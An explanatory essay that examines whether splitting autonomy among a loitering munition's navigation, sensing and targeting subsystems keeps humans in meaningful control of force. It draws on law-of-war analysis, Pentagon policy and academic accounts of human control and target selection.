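# Whether Dividing Autonomy Among a Weapon's Subsystems Keeps Humans in Control

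## What it means to divide a weapon's autonomy

A weapon's autonomy is divided when its subsystems have different degrees of independence from human operators. A drone may navigate on its own, for example, but need a person's approval before it attacks anything. Manufacturers usually describe such weapons as under human control because a person decides whether to use force. Critics doubt that the person still makes that decision in any useful sense. Their disagreement is part of a wider debate on autonomous weapons, which states have held since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Much of that debate concerns "meaningful human control", which is human involvement in the use of force that is substantial enough to count morally and legally, though there is no agreement on what it requires.

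### A loitering munition and its three subsystems

One example is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles an area until someone tells it to strike. An operator marks the area and launches the aircraft, which flies there on its own, circles, and searches the ground with its cameras. When its software finds something that resembles a target, it sends the picture to the operator and waits for the operator to approve or refuse the strike.

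This weapon is invented and simplified, but it is close to the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. Such munitions are having an outsized impact on war from Ukraine to the Middle East, according to Thomas (2026) in *Strategic Intelligence*. Bode and Watts (2023) describe the Harop in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of 24 such systems. It flies itself to a holding area that its crew sets before launch. An operator then watches the video, picks a target and starts the attack, and can still call it off. Bode and Watts find four points at which the operator can exercise control: choosing the area, changing the flight path, inspecting the target before authorising force, and aborting.

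The same company's older Harpy also flies itself to an area, but there it searches for radar signals in frequency bands that its crew has set in advance, and it can dive on a match without direct supervision. The person who launches a Harpy decides that radars in an area should be destroyed, and the weapon selects which radar to attack. The two weapons navigate in much the same way but differ in who chooses the specific target, at least as the manufacturer advertises them. Bode and Watts could not verify which modes armed forces actually use.

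The example munition has three subsystems: navigation, sensing and targeting. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, breaks any autonomous function of a physical machine into the capabilities to sense, decide and act. Navigation uses all three repeatedly during the flight, as it reads the aircraft's position, works out a course and moves the controls.

A weapon uses sensing to search for targets. Cameras collect data, and software looks in it for patterns that match stored examples of, say, a tank. The software relies on mathematical relationships in the data, which is not how people recognise things, so its mistakes differ from human ones. Boulanin cites an experiment in which a program labelled a lion as a library after the photograph was changed too slightly for people to notice.

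Targeting is the step in which a person or machine decides that a particular candidate is the one to attack now. In the example, the operator makes this decision.

The subsystems depend on one another. Navigation determines which ground the cameras see, and from what angle. The sensing subsystem then sends the operator a candidate target, as a picture, a location and perhaps a label. If the operator approves, the machine tracks the object and steers the final dive. So the machine produces what the operator sees before the decision and carries out the order after it. By the time the operator decides, the weapon may also have flown for a long time and be far from where it was launched. The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue can stay airborne for between 15 minutes and 6 hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. At launch, the operator may know what kind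 of object the weapon will look for but not where or when it will find one.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines autonomy, in its simplest sense, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. This definition is broad enough to include car airbags. Engineers sometimes distinguish three kinds of machine. An automatic machine, such as a tripwire, responds mechanically to a simple trigger. An automated machine follows more complex rules. An autonomous machine directs itself in ways nobody could tell directly from the code. Experts disagree about where the boundaries lie, and people often use the three words interchangeably.

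A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* gives the example of the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s without AI, and once a crew switches them on, they detect, track and fire at whatever fits a preset profile. Schraagen also argues that every machine's autonomy is limited, since people set the parameters within which it runs, and that human control is possible only because of these limits.

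A machine's complexity is a poor guide to how much its independence matters. A landmine and a toaster both run on very simple switches and operate without a person once someone has set them going, but the landmine's independence matters more because of its task. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that it is "meaningless" to call a machine autonomous without naming the function. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its lane while the passenger chooses the destination. Boulanin takes the same functional approach, which underlies the idea of dividing a weapon's autonomy. If autonomy belongs to functions, one weapon can have a lot of it in one function and none in another.

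Three common phrases describe a person's role in a machine's operation. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then waits for a person before it continues. With a human "on the loop", it continues by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", it runs and nobody can intervene. Writers often apply these phrases to whole weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), for example, quotes a definition of "human-on-the-loop weapons" as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them. A single label is misleading for a weapon with divided autonomy. The operator of the loitering munition is in the loop for the attack but on the loop for navigation, since they can redirect the aircraft but don't have to. Their role in the search depends on the design. An operator watching live video may notice what the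 software missed, but one who receives only the flagged pictures cannot. The operator's role can also change during a mission, which Boulanin calls "sliding autonomy".

Official language often avoids the phrase "human in the loop." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary from before the Pentagon revised its policy in 2023, points out that the phrase never appears in that policy. The 2023 revision, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most definitions of autonomous weapons rely on much the same test, according to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*. A weapon that picks its own targets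 is therefore autonomous under American policy even if a human supervises it and can override it. The same policy would class the loitering munition in the example as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator picks the targets.

### Why designers divide autonomy

Jamming can cut the connection between a drone and its pilot, which has pushed Ukrainian designers towards aircraft that need the pilot less. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people there still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that by August 2026 Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can complete a mission after losing contact with the operator. American planners expect the same problem in the Pacific. An article in War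 on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because forces may have to fight there without reliable communications, and that the human judgment to insist on is the judgment people exercise before they deploy a weapon.

A weapon that has to wait for approval may lose its link to the operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive replaced in 2023, required that a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an uncrewed platform be unable, if it lost contact, to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under that rule, the loitering munition could finish its dive on a target the operator had approved before the link failed, but could not select and engage a new one.

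Speed is another reason. Scharre and Horowitz found that by 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with modes in which the machine fires under human supervision, because the attacks they guard against leave a person too little time to respond. A munition that can circle for hours usually gives its operator more time, but officials at IAI, the maker of the Harpy and Harop, describe a smaller model as designed for moving targets that appear for only a few seconds.

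Dividing a weapon's autonomy also affects the operator's workload. An executive at AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, explained that the operator of its munition only indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer does the rest, including flying the aircraft. In theory this leaves the operator free to concentrate on the target. It also lets one person handle more weapons. The Polish company WB Group advertises that a single operator can "effectively control" up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once. Bode and Watts, who collected both statements, are sceptical that automation simply frees the operator to concentrate. They argue that it can complicate the operator's task even while shrinking it, because the operator now has to understand what the automated parts will do and where they stop being reliable.

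All of these are reasons to automate more. The reason to stop at the attack is the wish to keep lethal decisions human. That wish is partly legal, since the law of war places its demands on people, and partly moral and political. When the Department of Defense announced its 2023 directive, it restated that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the US senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. There may also be a military motive, as Valle remarks that full autonomy may be technically possible in Ukraine's drones but is hardly desirable militarily.

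### The case for divided autonomy

Designers who divide a weapon's autonomy hope to automate the functions that jamming, speed and workload require them to, while leaving the decision to kill to a person. The argument that this works has four premises.

- P1: Only some of a weapon's functions carry the judgment that must stay human.
- P2: Those functions are separable from the rest, so automating the rest leaves them untouched.
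- P3: The person who holds those functions has the information, the time and the power to judge and to refuse.
- P4: That person knows what the machine is doing at each moment.
- Conclusion: The weapon as a whole stays under meaningful human control.

P1 has the widest support of the four. Boulanin sorts autonomous functions into five areas: mobility, health management (a machine's upkeep of itself), interoperability with other machines and people, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. In 2016 he reported a growing consensus among diplomats and experts that the real concern is the last two, the "critical functions". Deciding whether to attack a truck in a field involves a judgment about someone's life, unlike deciding which way the munition banks over the field. The word "only" in P1 lets the argument move from control of a part to control of the whole, because if no other function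 involves this judgment, a person who controls the critical functions controls everything that has to stay human. There is less agreement on exactly which functions are critical. Boulanin includes detecting and identifying targets, while other definitions include just selecting and attacking them, so the munition's search software is critical under his definition but not under the narrower ones.

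P2 is a claim about how the parts of a weapon affect one another. "Untouched" means that when the operator looks at the picture of the truck and decides, the decision is as much the operator's own as it would have been if a person had flown the aircraft and searched the field by eye. Boulanin prefers to examine weapons function by function, but he does not make so strong a claim. He notes that the technologies behind better mobility may also improve autonomy in targeting.

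P3 and P4 both concern the operator and are easy to confuse. P3 is about the decision to attack. The operator needs to see enough of the truck and its surroundings to judge whether an attack is justified, have enough time to make that judgment, and be able to stop the machine from attacking. P4 is about whether the operator understands what the machine is doing. An operator might see the truck clearly and yet believe that the munition is still circling when it has begun its dive. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive called for something like both. To let operators "make informed and appropriate decisions in engaging targets", it required interfaces that trained operators would readily understand, that gave traceable feedback on the system's status, and that came with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

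The opposing claim is that the division leaves a human approving decisions the machine has already made. On this view, the software has done most of the judging by the time the picture of the truck reaches the operator, because it has searched the ground, discarded everything else and presented one object as a likely target. The operator then only approves or rejects the target, perhaps under fire and within seconds, with little to check the machine's suggestion against. Bode and Watts accept that most loitering munitions have a human in the loop, but worry about the quality of the control that results. They warn that operators under stress may trust the system's outputs uncritically, or may lack the situational awareness to assess a target meaningfully. An analysis on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) likewise found that most manufacturers describe the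 release of force as under an operator's control, but that it is uncertain how precisely operators control particular targeting decisions. If the critics are right, judgment passes to the machine in practice, even though the operator keeps the formal authority to decide.

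## What makes human control meaningful

The operator of the loitering munition can approve or refuse a strike on the truck. Whether that amounts to control depends on which of several competing accounts of control one accepts.

### The origin of the phrase

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate with a 2013 report on the United Kingdom's policy on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, found the phrase in an article on robotic warfare from more than a decade earlier, but they credit Article 36 with making it central to the debate by arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks.

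*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) attributes three conditions to the 2013 report. The people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and the reasons for proposing a particular target. An operator has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the outcome. The munition in the example meets the positive-action condition because it does not strike until someone approves. It may not meet the information condition, because a picture labelled "military truck" shows the operator what the software concluded but not why.

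Article 36 (2016) later based the requirement on two premises. One is that people widely regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. These premises don't settle how much more control than that is enough. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, treats the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that policymakers still have to define the concept. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this vagueness has been useful, since it may help bridge the gap between states with different positions. Horowitz and Scharre worry that the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only seems to settle the matter.

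People also disagree about why meaningful human control is needed when the law of war already exists. Some see it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with that law. Others see it as a separate requirement that could make a weapon illegal even if it complied with every existing rule. Article 36 wants an explicit requirement because it expects states to interpret the law more and more broadly without one, until human application of the law means very little.

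### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre based their own account partly on how armed forces already use weapons. They consider a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range to be in control, even though the pilot may have seconds to decide, knows only what sensors and computers report, and relies on another computer to guide the missile. The pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre contrast the pilot with a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on, without exercising any judgment.

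From cases like these they derive three components of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Developers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so as to ensure effective control over its use.

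"Enough" information can be much less than complete information. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which advocates limits on autonomous weapons, set a higher standard by asking that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that even simple weapons like thrown rocks can't be called back once released.

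On Horowitz and Scharre's account, the munition's operator probably has control if they watch the truck on live video for a minute and have learned in training which civilian vehicles the software tends to mistake for military ones. An operator with the same button and the same authority probably doesn't have control if they receive one blurred picture and have five seconds to answer. A weapon with divided autonomy can therefore be under human control on this account, but the way its functions are divided is not enough to show that it is.

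### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow a theory from the philosophy of free will. According to this theory, by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends that process beyond the human mind to include machines, so that a weapon and its operator can form a single decision-making system. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

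Tracking requires the system to respond, in a way people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the claim that children are present at the target, and M the method a soldier uses to find out. M tracks P if both of these are true:

- If children were present, M would indicate that they were.
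- If children were not present, M would not indicate that they were.

These conditions cover how a method would behave in other circumstances, so a method can have a perfect record and still fail to meet them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

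A weapon has to track people's reasons as well as facts. If the presence of children would make the commander want to stop the attack, the system has to stop it. Likewise, the strike should not go ahead if the truck is really an ambulance. The operator is part of the system, so it is enough that the operator would notice and refuse, even if the software cannot recognise the ambulance. This is the most favourable reading of divided autonomy, because a person can supply the moral understanding that the machine lacks. But it only works if an ambulance and an army truck would look different to the operator.

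Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The decision that makes someone responsible can come well before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink and drive.

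Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when no one has bad intentions. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they have too little training or experience with it. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control.

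The two conditions do not guarantee good behaviour. A commander satisfies both even if he carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Tracking is also hard to apply, because people have to agree on whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different moral views may disagree about whether a particular weapon passes.

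### Roles derived from the objections to autonomous weapons

In a 2019 report, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the reasons for wanting human control should determine what that control involves. They derive a role for the human from each of three common objections to autonomous weapons.

The first objection is that such weapons could not obey the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. The human therefore has to act as a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. The second objection is that nobody might be criminally responsible when a weapon does something that would be a crime if a person had decided to do it, so human control has to keep it possible to hold someone responsible. The last objection is that human dignity requires a moral agent to make decisions about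 people's lives, bodies and property. Anyone who rejects an objection, for example because they expect machines to obey the law better than soldiers do, has less reason to accept the human role based on it.

To perform these roles, operators need training in the weapon's limits, information they can understand, and an explanation of why the machine suggests an attack. In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini considered most deep neural networks unable to provide such information and explanations, and concluded that weapons that don't provide them are incompatible with meaningful human control.

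They also adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale, which describes how a person and a program can share the work of selecting and attacking targets. Different versions of the munition would fall on different levels of the scale.

| Level | Who does what | A version of the munition |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The operator searches live video and picks out the truck |
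| L2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | The software shows five vehicles and the operator chooses one |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | The software presents the truck and waits for an answer |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can stop it | The munition dives on the truck unless the operator intervenes |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within a mission set in advance | The munition attacks any truck it finds in the area |

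Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L1 or L2 by default. They might permit L3 where planners have already chosen the target, or in places like deserts and the high seas where there are no civilians. L4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons, such as guns that shoot down incoming shells. They consider L5 incompatible with meaningful control, except where limits on space and time are so strict that people have in effect chosen the targets. They also see loitering as a strong reason to require the higher levels of human control, because it makes a weapon's behaviour less predictable.

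The munition in the example is at L3. It loiters and looks for trucks that nobody chose in advance, so it would fail their default test even with an attentive operator. The Harop, whose operator picks the target from video, would be at L1. Horowitz and Scharre could accept the L3 munition if its operator knew enough. The disagreement is about whether it matters that the software narrows the choice to one candidate before the person is involved.

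### Judgment instead of control

The United States prefers to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its directive. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that American officials find the word "control" misleading and too restrictive because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. To distinguish control from judgment, the US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the United Nations talks, gives the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves the strikes it recommends by reflexively pressing a button. Such an operator would exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The paper adds that automation can be a way to carry out human judgment, as with air-defence systems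 that hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

This example is close to Article 36's case of the person at the "fire" button. Article 36 concludes that the person does not have substantive control, and the American paper concludes that control is the wrong thing to ask for. On both views, the power to approve is not enough. This weakens the case of manufacturers who defend divided autonomy on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. The munition's operator can redirect the aircraft, inspect the picture and abort the strike, yet may still exercise almost no judgment. Detecting when approval has become reflexive is a separate problem.

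In practice, the terms "control" and "judgment" overlap. Firlej and Taeihagh note that the American directive requires a weapon to stop or ask for more human input if it cannot complete an engagement as the operator intended, which amounts to direct control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO's principles use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The United Nations talks have moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states in September to keep a paragraph on human control and judgment in their draft text. Others want new wording, such as "mindful human control", which Holland Michel (2026) proposes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*.

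### How close to the attack a person must be

The American view leaves open when a person must exercise judgment. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists three ways to control an autonomous weapon: limiting the weapon itself, limiting the environment in which people use it, and having people interact with it during use. The dispute over timing is about whether the first two can be enough without the third.

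Some people think humans can control a weapon through decisions made before an attack. Commanders would decide what kinds of target it may attack, where and for how long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that NATO's existing targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under control even if no operator takes part in the attack. Commanders who follow the procedures use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and if they ignore them, the blame can be traced directly to their decision. The Dutch government has taken a similar position, known as the "wider loop". The case for it rests partly on the precedent of gunners and pilots, who already release weapons they can't recall. Horowitz and Scharre count this as effective control when trained operators understand the weapon's behavior and limits.

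Supporters of advance limits also suspect that stricter tests are bans in disguise. Horowitz and Scharre come close to saying this when they observe that many people who want to ban autonomous weapons propose meaningful human control because they expect such weapons to fail the test. The two also say that the 2014 standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control would arguably outlaw classes of weapons going back to the sling. Amoroso and Tamburrini openly accept that the arguments for human control are largely the same as the arguments for a ban. But they also criticise uniform tests that would prohibit long-accepted defensive weapons, and propose exceptions for these. The charge is stronger against a single strict rule for every weapon than against a proposal like theirs.

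O'Connell and Asaro insist that a person must make a decision close in time to each individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning in advance can work for known targets that planners can locate, but they think it works badly for targets that a weapon finds along the way, especially near civilians. The state still has a duty to protect those civilians after launch, but none of its people can influence what happens. A loitering weapon makes this worse, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while it circles.

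They compare two kinds of missile to show where limits set in advance stop being enough for human control. Some missiles can attack a line of tanks together and coordinate so that no two hit the same one. Each missile picks its own tank, but a person has already decided to destroy those tanks. The British Brimstone missile could instead search for targets within a box that an operator had drawn on the map, and the missile selected the specific targets. An early version worked only in this autonomous mode. Britain's air force considered it incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it asked for a change that would let people select the targets.

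Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two sides. They agree with Roorda that a person can control an event from far away and long beforehand. But they doubt that following procedures is enough, because commanders would have to understand how the weapon will perform on a particular battlefield, how robust its software is, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

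Roff and Moyes set the condition that a person should start the use of a technology "while the contextual information they are acting upon is still relevant". Twenty minutes over an empty desert may satisfy this, but six hours beside a busy road probably would not. Deciding close to the attack keeps the information fresh but does not make it sufficient. The munition's operator, who approves the strike moments before it happens, may know less about the truck than a planner who studied the same road all morning. Dividing autonomy lets a person decide close to the attack, which literally satisfies O'Connell and Asaro's demand, but it doesn't by itself supply the knowledge that would make that closeness useful.

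### Command instead of control

Some writers would replace the word "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) points out that some machines act too fast for people to follow, and others so slowly that people stop paying attention. Devitt therefore suggests an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would study the system in simulation, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and then authorise its future actions in detail.

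Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the term differently, basing it on mission command, a military practice in which commanders state the purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. They would extend this practice to machines. They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and a commander who micromanages them. They also say it depends on radio links that an enemy can jam, gives up the advantage of speed, and does not match how armed forces assign responsibility through command.

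Hepworth and colleagues present a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital as an example of mission command working well. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to favour concealment over speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once contact returns.

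The same story is less reassuring if the vehicle is a weapon. The commander can approve a detour afterwards, but no one can undo an attack outside the agreed limits. The story also covers only how to reach a destination. It leaves out the choice of whom to attack, which is what divides people over autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues admit that mission command normally relies on mutual trust, which a machine cannot return, and that researchers have not defined or measured what it means for a machine to understand a mission. They also acknowledge that soldiers may mistake a programming quirk for loyalty or intention.

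Other accounts of control suggest further objections. Hepworth and colleagues would ensure accountability at the level of the whole military unit, but tracing requires an individual who understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. Their criticism of control also applies mainly to a narrow version of it, in which an operator supervises the machine directly and can intervene. Horowitz and Scharre's version already includes missiles that nobody can recall. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the United Nations talks in March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots insisted that chains of command "will and must always be human". The coalition was not replying to this proposal, but its position is hard to reconcile with giving machines a place in those chains as subordinates.

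If a commander told the munition to stop enemy supplies from reaching a village and left the rest to it, nobody would need to approve the truck separately. The commander could instead keep that approval as one of the limits, which would make the weapon much like the one in the example. So describing human control as command does not determine which decisions a person has to keep.

### Why control of the parts may not add up

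Engineers can check some of these conditions one subsystem at a time. They can test whether the navigation keeps the aircraft inside its area, how often the sensing software mistakes a tractor for a truck, and whether an order to abort reaches the aircraft. They can confirm that the munition never strikes without approval. These checks cover part of Horowitz and Scharre's demand for a tested weapon, and Article 36's demand for a positive action. However, Roff and Moyes point out that a technology is predictable only in circumstances that people understand. The software that detected snow, for example, would have passed any test in which all the wolves stood in snow.

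Whether the operator has enough information is a question about the whole weapon, because it depends on where the aircraft flew, what the software discarded, how good the picture is and how long the operator has to look at it. Tracking also applies to the complete system of people and machines. Tracing depends on what particular people know and accept, so testing hardware cannot establish it.

Suppose every subsystem of the munition has passed its own test. The navigation system stays within the marked area, the software reliably flags trucks, and the operator has a full minute to decide and can refuse. On one mission, the navigation system takes a low approach from the side, which is within its limits. The truck is an ambulance with a red cross on its roof, but from that angle the camera image shows only a plain panel. The software correctly flags a truck, and the operator sees no reason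 to refuse and approves the strike. Each part has worked as designed, but the system as a whole has failed to track the fact that mattered most. The operator controlled the approval but not the information it was based on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that people in the loop may influence some parts of a process but not others that matter more morally.

A weapon with divided autonomy may still be under human control. Developers could test the assembled munition with its operators in realistic conditions, find the problem with the camera angle and require a second look from above. The American directive already calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. But the evidence for control would then come from tests of the whole weapon, and a list of subsystems with a person assigned to the last one could not replace those tests.

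Defenders of divided autonomy can also point out that armed forces have always divided the work of an attack. A pilot may bomb a building that lawyers, analysts and commanders selected days before. Horowitz and Scharre consider this compatible with control, because each person is responsible for their own part and may rely on the others without trusting them blindly. In the pilot's case, people handle every part that involves judgment. In the munition, software decides which of the vehicles in the area the operator will see. The comparison with the pilot holds if the software is only searching, but if its selection is already part of the judgment about whom to attack, no person made that part of the judgment, however carefully the operator handled the rest.

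## Which functions carry the decision to use force

The software in the loitering munition selects which vehicles its operator will see. According to P1, only some of a weapon's functions carry the judgment that must stay human, so it matters whether this selection is one of them. Hardly anyone thinks a person has to control the rudder, but it is hard to list the functions that do carry the judgment, and diplomats have been revising that list for more than a decade.

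### Critical functions

The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014. According to Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, it was meant to distinguish automation that raises legal and ethical concerns from automation that doesn't. Modern weapons automate navigation, flight control, communications and self-diagnosis without much controversy. Switzerland made the same point in 2018, telling the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons that "the nature of the tasks that are performed autonomously" is what matters.

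The ICRC first listed four functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it listed two, selecting and attacking, but it now defined selecting to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, so the scope changed little. The United Kingdom, by contrast, separated detection from selection in 2018. It argued that a gun like the Phalanx detects targets that fit parameters set by its controller but does not select them by any reasoning of its own, and that detection is a technical matter machines can handle.

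The munition's search software performs a critical function under the ICRC's 2015 definition but probably not under the British view, and both are compatible with P1. Wide support for P1 therefore shows agreement that a line should be drawn between critical and non-critical functions, but not where. Navigation is usually treated as non-critical. In September 2026, for example, Turkey stated its understanding that the expert group's text did not preclude autonomous navigation within limits a person had authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. Sensing, which accounts for most of the processing before the operator sees anything, can be classed either way.

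### Target selection as a process

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, pointed out in 2017 that people use "target selection" to mean two different things. Some mean the moment when a sensor recognises a target, and others mean the long deliberation in which military staff plan and develop targets. Two delegates could therefore agree that humans must select targets while having different activities in mind.

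Sari, who credits Ekelhof with the distinction, works through the deliberation in detail, using NATO's procedure for planned attacks:

1. NATO's political council approves the kinds of target that staff may consider.
2. Intelligence staff find and locate objects of interest.
3. They work out what each object is, what it does and how much it matters to the enemy.
4. A quality check tests whether the intelligence is accurate and current.
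5. Reviewers decide whether the object is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack.
6. Staff nominate and rank the approved targets, and the commander signs off the final list.
7. Just before the attack, the people carrying it out confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

For a target that turns up during an operation, such as the truck in the field, a small team quickly goes through much the same checks. Somebody discards candidates at nearly every step, so selection is the whole filtering process, not just the last choice. Sari concludes that even an autonomous weapon doesn't select targets entirely by itself, because people have already chosen the category of target, built the profile that the weapon looks for and decided how close a match must be. In principle, though, a machine could do any of the steps. Armed forces already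 use software at every stage, although no existing system automates them all.

This helps defenders of divided autonomy in one respect, since people exercise more judgment over an attack than the final click alone involves. But it also makes the claim that "a person selects the target" much weaker than it sounds, because the munition's operator chooses only from what remains after the software has filtered everything in the area. The subsystem is also an awkward unit for P1. Sensing includes steadying the camera, which involves no judgment about whom to attack, and discarding all but one of the vehicles in view, which arguably does.

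### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of war gives a more precise way to divide the work. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military ones. Sari breaks this duty into four components:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
- assessing how reliable that information is
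- characterizing the target in law, which means deciding whether it is something the attacker may lawfully attack
- confirming the specific target, which Sari calls "individuation": making sure that the object about to be hit is the one that the attacker has assessed

The last component matters most to Sari's argument. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher. It could be an ice-cream van, to use the example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's analysis. Sari finds support for this reading in a 1958 draft of the rule, which required attackers to make sure objectives were "duly identified", and in Norway's military manual, which expects a planned attack to locate "the right person". The duty also lasts until the attack, and under the Danish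 and Norwegian manuals, putting someone on an approved target list doesn't satisfy it.

"Everything feasible" describes how much effort an attacker must make, and states disagree about how certain the attacker must be. Under Norway's manual, a target must be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain use a standard of reasonable certainty. If a weapon finds its own targets, someone has to turn such a standard into a confidence threshold before launch.

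Sari applies the four components to two Israeli weapons, the Harpy (the radar-seeking munition described earlier) and Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided munition that learns what a type of target looks like and compares this with its camera images. Normally the operator chooses a target type and assigns a target to each SPICE-250 before release. Sari considers a more autonomous, hypothetical use based on the weapon's features, in which the SPICE-250 searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, then ranks what it finds.

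| Component | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Machine: detects radar signals in its area | Machine: searches the area with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | Machine: compares signals with a stored library, to a confidence level people set | Machine: compares images with learned features, to a confidence level people set |
| Legal characterization | Human, before launch: active hostile radars are military objectives | Human, before launch: the chosen types of vehicle are military objectives |
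| Confirming the specific target | Machine: decides that this signal comes from a hostile radar | Machine: decides that this object is one of those vehicles and tracks it until impact |

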